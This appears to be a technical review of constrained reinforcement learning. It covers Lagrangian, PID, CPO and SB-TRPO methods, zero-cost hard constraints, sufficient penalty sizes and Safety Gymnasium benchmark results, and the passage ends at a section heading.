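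The average cost over all the policies is close to the limit. Each update adds at least α times the excess cost to λ, so after T updates from λ = 0, the average excess is at most λ / (αT). With λ near 20 and T = 1,000, this bound is about 0.007, and it keeps shrinking as T grows if λ stays bounded.

Methods that update the policy and the multiplier together are called primal-dual methods, and their standard guarantees apply to this average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the guarantees are for a mixture policy, which picks one of the stored policies at random. Storing every version of a large network takes a lot of memory, and the limit holds only on average over the random choice. If the robot picks a policy again before each episode, it behaves almost exactly as if it tossed a coin each time. If engineers pick once and keep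 that policy permanently, they have a roughly even chance of getting a robot that always takes the corridor.

A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) still tends to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes this to the update rule, which adds up past violations. The weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. The high weight then pushes the cost well below the limit, the weight falls, and the agent returns to riskier behaviour. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow overshoot in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, the predecessor of the Safety Gymnasium robot tasks.

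### Ways to steady the price

One remedy is to change the penalty weight λ slowly. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, which trains the agent on the penalised reward r − λc with three learning rates. The critic, a network that predicts future penalised reward, learns fastest. The policy changes more slowly, and λ changes slowest of all, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of λ.

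Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges with probability one to a policy that meets the limit. The proof assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the limit. Otherwise, training could get stuck at a policy that exceeds the limit but whose cost no small change would reduce. The proof doesn't guarantee that the final policy is the best one available. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier can let the agent go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

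In six simulated robot tasks with a 25% limit on average motor torque, RCPO finished between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly above the limit in three. No fixed penalty coefficient worked across all six. A coefficient of 0.1 reduced torque to 13.6% on a two-legged walker but left it at 32.8% on a swimming robot. On a running robot, the same coefficient held torque to 13.9% but the reward was about zero, whereas RCPO earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque. On the walker, however, the fixed coefficient earned 824 and RCPO only 592.

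PPO-Lagrangian adds the changing multiplier λ to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that clips its objective to discourage large changes to the policy in a single update. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the action leads to more reward than the policy's average choice in that state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the constrained version as a small change to the code that replaces the reward advantage A_r with A_r − λA_c, where A_c is the advantage calculated for cost. If an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.15, its combined advantage is 0.5 at λ = 10 and −1 at λ = 20, so raising λ from 10 to 20 makes PPO discourage the action instead of encouraging it. The textbook warns that this method can still oscillate.

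Stooke and colleagues changed the multiplier update itself. They borrowed PID control, a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity such as temperature near a target. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,prev))

The term I is the running total of the excess cost, kept at zero or above, and J_c,prev is the cost at the previous update. The three K values are settings. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

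Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 35, and the integral I is now 100. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the Lagrange multiplier is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the cost falls to 25 at the next update, the multiplier drops to 1. The integral term alone would have given 1 both times. That term is still needed because the other two vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, and the agent still needs a positive multiplier to stay there.

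In the Safety Gym experiments, the proportional term reduced the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The right multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If the corridor and the detour gave rewards of 100 and 60, the critical multiplier would be 200, and the ordinary update would need ten times as many steps to reach it. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and the learning curves were nearly the same whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

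*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the Lagrange multiplier with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. Its tests were all in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and argues that using a network to learn a separate multiplier for each state makes it worse.

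### Making the last policy meet the limit

The corridor policy jumps because its best response to the price is all or nothing. Theorists smooth the response by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. If w is the weight on the bonus, the robot's best probability of taking the corridor is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 0.2λ)/w))

With w = 1, p is 0.60 at λ = 18, 0.50 at λ = 20 and 0.40 at λ = 22. The update with α = 3 settles at λ = 20, so the last policy is the coin toss that meets the limit. If w is as small as 0.01, p again drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around λ = 20, and the same update keeps λ oscillating.

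Ding and Zhang (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, used an entropy bonus and a penalty on the multiplier. They showed how quickly the policy itself approaches an optimal one when the policy and multiplier are updated at comparable speeds, which they believed was the first such result for CMDPs. Lu and colleagues later removed a common assumption in such proofs, that an episode can start in any state. Their fastest primal-dual method needs about 1/m^3.5 policy updates, apart from logarithmic factors, to bring both the lost reward and the violation below a margin m. Making the margin ten times smaller therefore takes about 3,200 times as many updates. A method that solves the penalised problem accurately before each multiplier update scales as 1/m², so it needs only 100 times as many.

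These results apply to policies stored as tables and to log-linear policies, which weight given features of each state and action. They do not cover the deep networks used in most experiments, and the final policy may still exceed the limit by the margin.

### Limiting the cost of each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, aimed to keep every policy close to the limit during training. Their algorithm, CPO, chooses the next policy by solving this problem:

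maximise E[A_r(s, a)], subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy and π is a candidate for the next one. The averages use states that the current policy visits and actions that the candidate would choose there. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The trust region is the set of policies within δ of the current one.

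For the first constraint, CPO uses data it already has to predict the candidate policy's cost. The prediction is approximate because the candidate will visit different states from the current policy. The trust region keeps the two policies close enough for the prediction to be useful.

Solving this problem exactly is too expensive for a large network, so CPO approximates it. If Δ is the change in the network's weights, the approximate problem is:

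maximise gᵀΔ, subject to J_c(π_k) − d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the weights change. The cost constraint is now a linear approximation. CPO finds the multipliers for this small problem from scratch at every update. It then shortens the step, if necessary, until the sampled estimates satisfy both constraints.

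Sometimes no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost down to the limit. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost the most:

Δ = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

With a single weight, b = 2, H = 1 and δ = 0.01, the largest allowed step is 0.141, which changes the predicted cost by 0.283. If the policy is 0.5 above the limit, the recovery step leaves it about 0.217 above. The next update can then reach the limit and optimize reward again.

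### How much CPO can exceed the limit

For an exact solution of the original update, Achiam and colleagues proved this bound on the new policy's expected cost:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

ε measures how much the expected discounted cost changes if the agent chooses one action with the new policy and then follows the old policy for the rest of the episode, compared with following the old policy throughout. It is the largest absolute change over all states in which the agent could take that action.

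The extra term accounts for the change in which states the agent visits. The factor √(2δ) comes from converting the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence into a limit on how far action probabilities can move. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because small changes in behaviour accumulate and change which states the agent visits, and the other comes from adding up the resulting costs over the episode.

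With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is √0.02 × 0.99 × ε / 0.01², or about 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is not useful once ε exceeds about 0.07. To keep the slack below 0.1, ε must be below about 0.00007. Dividing δ by 100 still leaves a slack of about 140ε. With the original δ and γ = 0.9, the slack is about 13ε.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that in theory keeps the cost within the limit if training starts from a compliant policy, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice. CPO takes larger steps, which can push the cost over the limit by a bounded amount. The bound does not cover errors from the straight-line approximation and from sampling, or the recovery step. To compensate, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin based on a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an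 unsafe state to the cost in most of their experiments.

In those experiments, simulated robots ran in circles inside a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training, but its cost spiked earlier. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method approximately met the limit until it learned to run at around iteration 350. The multiplier on the cost then rose too slowly to keep the robot within the limit. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks, but it could greatly reduce the reward.

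### Later comparisons

These results from 2017 did not settle which approach is better. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO builds on. Achiam had led the work on CPO. In *Safety Gym*, its announcement of the benchmark, OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO" and said the finding overturned an earlier result. Stooke and colleagues summarised the comparison more cautiously, saying that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

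The advantage of PID control did not appear in every test either. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposed a competing method, found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, it reported these costs during training:

| Method | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in about 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
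| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.7 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.7 | 83 |

PID-Lagrangian had the lowest mean of the four but the worst extreme episodes.

CPO's trust-region update remains in use. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, builds a new algorithm on it.

### Which policies the guarantees cover

The guarantees differ in which policy they cover and in what they assume:

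| Method | What meets the expected-cost limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | The computed policy, exactly | Finite problem with known transitions |
| Standard primal-dual method | A random mixture of the training policies, within a margin | Multiplier stays bounded |
| RCPO | The policy at convergence | Every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the limit |
| Method of Lu and colleagues | The last policy, within a margin | Tabular policy, or log-linear policy with good features |
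| CPO | Each new policy, within the slack | Exact solution of the theoretical update |

PID control has less theory behind it. Stooke and colleagues used a simplified continuous-time model to analyse how its terms damp oscillation, and left a more rigorous analysis for future work. Other theoretical work bounds the total violation during learning.

Even when the conditions hold, engineers usually have to estimate the expected cost from a limited number of episodes. Suppose a policy causes a violation in 15% of episodes and the limit is 10%. In a test of 100 episodes, it has about a one-in-ten chance of causing violations in ten or fewer and appearing to comply. A test of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly show that it exceeds the limit.

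## Does a cost limit of zero or a large penalty produce a hard constraint?

In small problems with known probabilities, algorithms built for averages can impose a per-step limit through either an expected-cost limit of zero or a very large penalty for each violation. The zero limit works because no episode can have a cost below zero, so an agent can't offset a violation in one episode against others. In tests on simulated robots with a zero limit, however, no method kept more than 93% of episodes free of violations on the harder tasks.

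### Why zero is a special limit

Suppose costs are never negative, and a policy has some chance of a violation at step t. Then there is a number m above zero such that the cost at that step is at least m with some positive probability q. This adds at least γ^t m q to the expected cost, and no other step can cancel it. An expected cost of zero therefore rules out a violation at every step, and a policy that never causes a violation obviously has an expected cost of zero. In symbols:

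E[Σ γ^t c_t] = 0 if and only if P(c_t = 0 at every t) = 1

Wagner and colleagues use this equivalence to state a hard constraint in a form that existing algorithms can use. The equivalence fails if costs can be negative, because positive and negative costs can cancel out.

A zero limit also removes some oddities of average limits. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in systems without randomness, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process confined to the feasible set, the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. The agent no longer needs to choose actions at random, and the best policy no longer depends on how often episodes begin in each state. The delivery robot, for example, drives around the crowd however often it starts in the yard.

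All of this holds only when the cost limit is exactly zero. If each violation has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy with an expected discounted cost of 0.001 could still cause a violation at step 500 in 15% of episodes. Without discounting, an expected total cost of 0.001 means that at most one episode in a thousand contains a violation.

### What goes wrong during learning

Slater's condition requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, so it always fails when the limit is zero. This causes no problem in the corridor example, where any Lagrange multiplier above 20 makes the robot take the detour. But Slater's condition normally ensures that a finite multiplier exists, and some problems with a zero limit have none.

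With a limit of zero, the excess cost is never negative, so the standard update never lowers the multiplier λ, as Wagner and colleagues point out. In the corridor example with α = 3, λ rises by 0.6 per update and reaches 20.4 after 34 updates. The robot then switches to the detour and λ stays constant, without the oscillation that a positive limit caused.

In a harder problem, a poor early policy can push λ up, and λ cannot fall once the policy has improved. Wagner and colleagues describe the results as very sensitive to λ's starting value, because a low value can leave the policy unsafe and a high one can make it permanently overcautious. PID control only partly solves this problem, because its running total cannot fall, although its terms for the current cost and the recent change in cost can.

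The multiplier also keeps rising if every useful policy carries some risk. Suppose the detour causes a violation once in a hundred trips, and the robot can stay parked for a reward of 0. Once λ passes 600, the robot always stays parked, which is the correct solution to the problem as posed but perhaps not the one the designer wanted.

As the policy gets safer, the learner has fewer violations to learn from. If one episode in a thousand contains a violation, a batch of 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing none. The estimated cost is then zero, and the update responds only to reward. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) mentions that Lagrangian versions of Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, train less robustly when violations are infrequent. Checking the result is also slow, because an engineer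 needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand.

The usual policies cannot reach an expected cost of zero if an unsafe action is available. A softmax policy exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so even an action whose score is 10 below the best one keeps a probability of about 0.00005. A Gaussian policy adds random noise to an average action. If steering four or more standard deviations to one side of the average causes a crash, the chance of a crash is about 0.00003 per step but 3% over a thousand steps. Engineers can switch off the noise after training and use the average action, but the algorithm measured the cost of the policy with noise.

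### How large the penalty has to be

A fixed penalty avoids the need to adjust λ, but the designer has to know how large to make it. If the corridor causes a violation with probability p and each violation incurs a penalty C, the corridor is worth 10 − pC, against 6 for the detour. The robot prefers the detour only if C is above 4/p, which is 20 at p = 0.2 and 4,000 at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, even a penalty of 1,000, which is 100 times the reward, lowers the value of the corridor only from 10 to 9.

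If a CMDP has finitely many states and actions, and some policy never causes a violation, a large enough finite penalty produces a hard constraint. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that do not change over time. The designer could take each of these that can cause a violation and divide its extra reward over the best safe policy by its expected cost. Any penalty above the largest ratio makes all the unsafe policies worse than the best safe one.

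With continuous actions, there may be no largest ratio of reward to violation probability. Suppose a robot chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, earns a reward of a, and causes a violation with probability a². With a penalty of λ it maximises a − λa², and the best speed is a = 1/(2λ) for any λ of at least 0.5. At λ = 100 the robot moves at 0.005 and causes a violation once in 40,000 episodes, and at λ = 1,000 the rate is one in 4 million. Only a speed of zero is completely safe, but no finite penalty makes the robot choose it, because near zero a small increase in speed brings far more reward than risk. If the violation probability were a instead of a², any penalty above 1 would stop the robot completely.

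One in 4 million may be good enough, but large penalties make learning harder. With p = 0.001 and C = 4,000, the penalised reward of a corridor trip has a standard deviation of about 126. The robot would need about 16,000 trips, including about 16 violations, to estimate the average reward to within about 1. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

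### When a finite penalty is proven to work

Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty suffices under conditions that also cover some continuous systems. The system must be deterministic and the rewards bounded. There must also be a number T such that an agent in an unrecoverable state, one from which it can no longer avoid failure, always fails within T steps. In discrete time, any penalty above the following value is enough:

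C* = [R_U (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_U is the highest reward available in an unrecoverable state. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leaves the agent outside the feasible set, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that keeps it inside. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any feasible state. The expression in square brackets bounds the gain from leaving the feasible set. Dividing by γ^T compensates for discounting, since the penalty can arrive up to T steps later.

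If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0, and the other quantities take their worst values, the formula gives:

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure T | Sufficient penalty C* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 68 |

A short-sighted agent needs a much larger penalty to avoid failures that come slowly. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that when one unrecoverable state leads to another, the penalty should apply to the earlier one. For a robot on a shelf, that means penalising it for going over the edge instead of for hitting the floor.

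The penalty needed also depends on the reward design. In a simplified satellite model with γ = 0.6, the satellite had to stay within a range of distances. When its only reward was 1 for being at rest at the target, any positive penalty was enough. Denser rewards, which designers often add to speed up learning, required larger penalties. A reward for being near the target at any speed required a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect it even while heading for an unavoidable crash. A reward function that discouraged high speeds and thruster use required a penalty of 136.

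*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) takes a similar approach but applies the penalty repeatedly. The agent stays in an unsafe state forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, the best possible return after it is lower than the worst possible safe return when C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, C must exceed about 1.9 per step. The discounted sum of these penalties is about 19 at the time of failure, similar to the one-off penalty of 23 in the table.

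Designers seldom know the numbers in these formulas. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates the penalty as it learns, using running estimates of the lowest and highest rewards and values. It receives the current penalty estimate as its reward whenever it enters an unsafe state. The penalty can still be too small at first, before the agent has encountered the relevant risks.

The proof by Massiani and colleagues does not cover the corridor, because the violation there is random. They expect the proof to extend to random disturbances if there are states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. Without such states, they expect penalties to harm performance. They also do not settle whether any finite penalty is enough for a policy stored in a neural network. Changing the network's estimates for unsafe states also changes its estimates for safe ones, so one step in the proof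 no longer holds.

### Ending or shortening the episode

A designer can end the episode at the first violation instead of choosing a penalty. The agent then loses the reward it would have earned later, so the effective penalty depends on how much of the episode is left.

Suppose the robot makes ten crossings per episode, and a violation ends the episode but the robot keeps the reward for that crossing. The corridor earns 4 more than the detour but has a 0.2 probability of losing the reward from all later crossings, so it is the better choice whenever those crossings are worth less than 20. Working backwards from the last crossing shows that the robot takes the detour for the first seven crossings and the corridor for the last three. About 49% of episodes contain a violation. If violations did not end the episode, the robot would always take the corridor, and 89% of episodes would contain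 a violation.

If rewards are negative, ending the episode early can increase the total reward. For example, a robot that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a distant goal may lose less by crashing at once.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the episode gradually, and only in the learner's calculations. The simulation itself continues. Each step has a continuation probability α, which multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor:

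r̃ = αr and γ̃ = γα, with α = e^(−λc) in their experiments

Here λ sets how strongly a violation counts. With λ = 0.2, a violation with a cost of 1 gives α = 0.82, so the agent loses 18% of the reward for that step and 18% of the value of all later rewards. After ten such violations, later rewards count for 14% of their usual value.

This calculation corresponds to a constraint on "survival", where the imagined episode ends at each step with probability 1 − α. The constraint sets a minimum probability of surviving until a random time T, where T = t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. Adding a constant η to every reward makes survival worth more, and η is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

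This is still a penalty, as the corridor example shows. Suppose a violation cancels the whole reward for a single trip. The corridor is then worth 8, more than the detour's 6. With a survival bonus η added, the robot compares 0.8(10 + η) with 6 + η and chooses the detour only if η is above 10. For a violation probability p, the threshold is 4/p − 10, so at p = 0.001, η has to exceed 3,990. Rare violations therefore require a very large survival bonus, just as they required a very large penalty.

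Milosevic and colleagues state that their method provides no hard guarantee for individual states or actions, because it discourages risky actions without prohibiting them. The method also assumes non-negative rewards, so they added a constant to the rewards in benchmark tasks that had negative ones. On one navigation task with an average cost limit of 25, neither version of their method met the limit after a million steps. One version met it after three million, with an average cost of 23.3.

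Their main application suits the method better. They trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk, with limits on quantities such as joint torque and the force on the feet. Exceeding one of these limits only makes the gait worse. The method's gait was about as realistic as an established method's, and it reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the established method.

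### How CPO gets stuck at a zero limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) takes a recovery step when no policy within its trust region meets the cost limit. This step reduces cost and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues show that such steps can trap the policy when the limit is zero.

In their example, the agent can enter a state that yields a reward of 1. Once there, it chooses between an action that incurs a cost and one that does not. The best policy always enters the state and takes the safe action, earning the full reward with zero cost.

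Let x be the probability of entering and y the probability of then taking the costly action. Reward is proportional to x, and expected cost is proportional to xy. If CPO starts at x = y = 0.5, it can reduce the cost by lowering either probability. A recovery step never raises x, because making the same change to y while keeping x fixed would give a lower cost and stay closer to the current policy.

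CPO also never leaves recovery in this example. To reach a cost of exactly zero, it would have to reduce x or y to zero, but no single update can do this because the Kullback–Leibler divergence that defines the trust region would be infinite. The agent therefore never enters more often than it did at the start and earns at most half of the available reward, although a policy with no cost could earn all of it.

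### Asking for part of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO, the algorithm that Wagner and colleagues propose, requires each update to make only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available. If c* is the lowest cost within the trust region around the current policy π_k, the idealised update is:

maximise J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*) and D(π_k, π) ≤ δ

Suppose the current cost is 0.25 and the lowest cost within the trust region is 0.17. With β = 0.75, the update chooses the highest-reward policy in that region with a cost of at most 0.19. In the example above, it can use more of the allowed change to make the costly action rarer, and reduce visits to the rewarding state less sharply. Setting β = 1 recovers CPO, including its recovery steps.

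Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem with exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value for any β above 0 and up to 1. The cost therefore tends to zero if some policy has zero cost. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best that any policy with the lowest achievable cost can earn.

The proof uses mixtures of policies. If the cost settled above its minimum, mixing a little of a lower-cost policy into the current one would lower the cost while staying within the trust region, so the update would have to reduce the cost further. If the reward settled too low, mixing in some of the highest-reward minimum-cost policy would raise it. With β below 1, this mixture still makes the required cost reduction, so the update would have to do at least as well. The theorem describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity, so it does not guarantee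 a cost of exactly zero after any finite number of updates.

For neural networks, the algorithm computes one step that raises reward, Δ_r, and one that lowers cost, Δ_c, and combines them:

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

It chooses the smallest μ that achieves the required predicted reduction in cost. Suppose the reward step would raise cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the required reduction is 1.5, so μ = 2.5/3, or about 0.83. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the cost falls, and the reward does not fall as long as the cost step doesn't lower it. Real training uses estimated gradients, so neither result is certain at every update.

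### What Safety Gymnasium measures

The tests used Safety Gymnasium, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) as an extension of OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, simulated robots push a box, drive to a goal or circle an area while avoiding hazards or staying within boundaries. In its velocity tasks, robots must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Rewards can be negative, for example when a robot moves away from its goal.

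The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot can touch hazards for 25 steps in every episode and still stay within the limit.

Eckel and colleagues list the measures that benchmarks of this kind commonly report: average return, average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Some also report the average of the worst outcomes. None of these measures distinguishes one long violation from many short ones with the same total, so Eckel and colleagues propose a measure based on the longest unbroken run of violations, as a share of the episode. On one of their own navigation tasks, a Lagrangian version of Soft Actor-Critic ended with a lower cost than CPO, but its worst runs of violations during training were longer.

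Wagner and colleagues add two measures for hard constraints. Safety probability is the fraction of episodes with no violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. If a robot earns 10 in each of 100 episodes and has a violation in 30 of them, its safety probability is 0.7 and its safe reward is 7. Safe reward is flawed when returns are negative, because counting an episode with a violation as zero then improves the score.

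### Results at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms, all with the cost limit set to zero. They trained each for 20 million steps with five random seeds, on navigation tasks at the hardest level and on two velocity tasks. The table lists safety probability and then safe reward for SB-TRPO and three of the ten.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
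|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99 / 7.5 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 11 | 0.86 / 7.5 |
| Point Push | 0.79 / 0.33 | 0.77 / −1.2 | 0.78 / −0.49 | 0.59 / −0.29 |
| Car Push | 0.71 / 0.38 | 0.93 / −1.3 | 0.89 / −0.19 | 0.65 / −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 / 1.6 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 0.66 / 1.4 | 0.82 / −0.73 | 0.75 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 1.2 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 / 860 | 1.0 / 880 | 0.60 / 72 | 0.58 / 510 |
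| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 / 48 | 0.99 / −3.8 | 0.33 / 1.3 | 0.57 / 18 |

No method came close to perfect safety on the four push and goal tasks. The highest safety probabilities among the eleven methods were 0.84 on Point Push, 0.93 on Car Push, 0.88 on Point Goal and 0.89 on Car Goal. On each task, the safest method had a negative safe reward. Videos show that CPO got its scores on Car Goal by keeping the robot away from the part of the area where the task takes place.

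SB-TRPO was the only method with a clearly positive safe reward on all seven tasks and a safety probability above one half on each. That is a useful improvement, but about a third of its episodes on the two goal tasks still contained a violation. Its average cost on Point Goal was 18, which is within the usual limit of 25 but implies an average of about 56 in the episodes with violations.

Even SB-TRPO's safety probability of 1.0 on Hopper Velocity is rounded, since its average cost there was 0.00028. The measurements come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the robots were still sampling actions at random from their policies. Five runs of 50 episodes with no violations would still be consistent with a true violation rate of one in a hundred episodes.

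For a designer who accepts more risk, other methods did better on some tasks. P3O, which raises its penalty weight to a fixed maximum, earned a safe reward of 94 on Swimmer Velocity with a safety probability of 0.88. On Point Push, its safe reward of 0.23 and safety probability of 0.78 were within the seed-to-seed variation in SB-TRPO's results.

The comparison may also favour SB-TRPO somewhat. The existing algorithms ran with a software library's default settings, and most were designed for positive limits. Wagner and colleagues chose β = 0.75 after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, though they used it for every task. In their theorem, every β below 1 eventually leads to the same cost and reward, but in the experiments, higher values gave more safety and lower values gave more reward, along a nearly straight line. The designer therefore still has to choose how much reward to give up for safety,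 even though the formal limit is zero.

### The same algorithms with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues trained four of the existing algorithms again with a limit of 15 to see what a positive limit would change. One of them, C-TRPO, is related to CPO and reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies. The table gives safety probability and safe reward at each limit.

| Algorithm | Limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
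|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.81 / 11 | 0.78 / −0.49 | 0.79 / 0.09 | 0.33 / 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 15 | 0.44 / 6.8 | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.82 / −0.18 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| CPO | 0 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.77 / −1.2 | 0.86 / −1.3 | 0.99 / −3.8 |
| CPO | 15 | 0.54 / 8.3 | 0.61 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| RCPO | 0 | 0.90 / 10 | 0.84 / −0.48 | 0.85 / −0.01 | 0.67 / 7.0 |
| RCPO | 15 | 0.61 / 9.4 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.71 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
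| C-TRPO | 0 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.83 / −1.4 | 0.88 / −2.2 | 0.97 / −18 |
| C-TRPO | 15 | 0.69 / 11 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 1.2 | 0.009 / 0.05 |

On Swimmer Velocity, all four algorithms used the allowance in nearly every episode. Their safe reward ended close to zero because almost no episode counted as safe, so the low score does not mean that the robots stopped swimming.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the higher limit greatly reduced safety without substantially improving reward. On Car Circle, this is true of TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO but not of CPO or C-TRPO. Safe reward, which counts every unsafe episode as zero, rose from 0.96 to 8.3 for CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO. At a limit of zero, both were safe mainly because they hardly performed the task. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO on both measures.

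These results support the more basic objection to a positive limit, which is that the same limit can be strict in one task and loose in another. Wagner and colleagues estimate that an agent needs a cost allowance of around 17 to learn the hardest navigation tasks and around 10 to learn Point Push, but well below 1 for the velocity and circle tasks.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy gradient estimates and partly to the cost signal. In the push and goal tasks, a robot incurs zero cost whether it passes just beside a hazard or stays far away, so it gets little warning before contact. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO policies that had reached near-zero cost sometimes drifted back over the boundary for a while, because the update doesn't account for how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards during deployment, such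 as filters that block unsafe actions.

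## Which limits lie between an average and a guarantee?

Between a limit on average cost and a ban on all violations, a designer can limit how often episodes go wrong or how costly the worst ones are. In the table, C is an episode's total cost, and δ and α are small shares such as 0.05.

| Limit | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Joint chance constraint | P(any violation in the episode) ≤ δ | Any number of violations in a share δ of episodes |
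| Chance limit at each step | P(violation at step t) ≤ δ for every t | A violation in every episode, if episodes are long |
| Quantile limit | P(C > d) ≤ δ | Costs of any size in a share δ of episodes |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Mean cost of the worst α share of episodes ≤ d | Some episodes above d, if the rest of the worst share cost less |

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes limits on the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold from limits on the probability of a violation at each step. The two can differ greatly. For example, if each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.001 chance of a violation, about 63% of episodes contain at least one.

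If violations at different steps are not independent, the same probability of 0.001 per step can mean that anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of 1,000-step episodes contain a violation. The share is 0.1% if those episodes violate the constraint at every step and the rest never do, and 100% if every episode has exactly one violation, at a random step.

### From expected counts to chances

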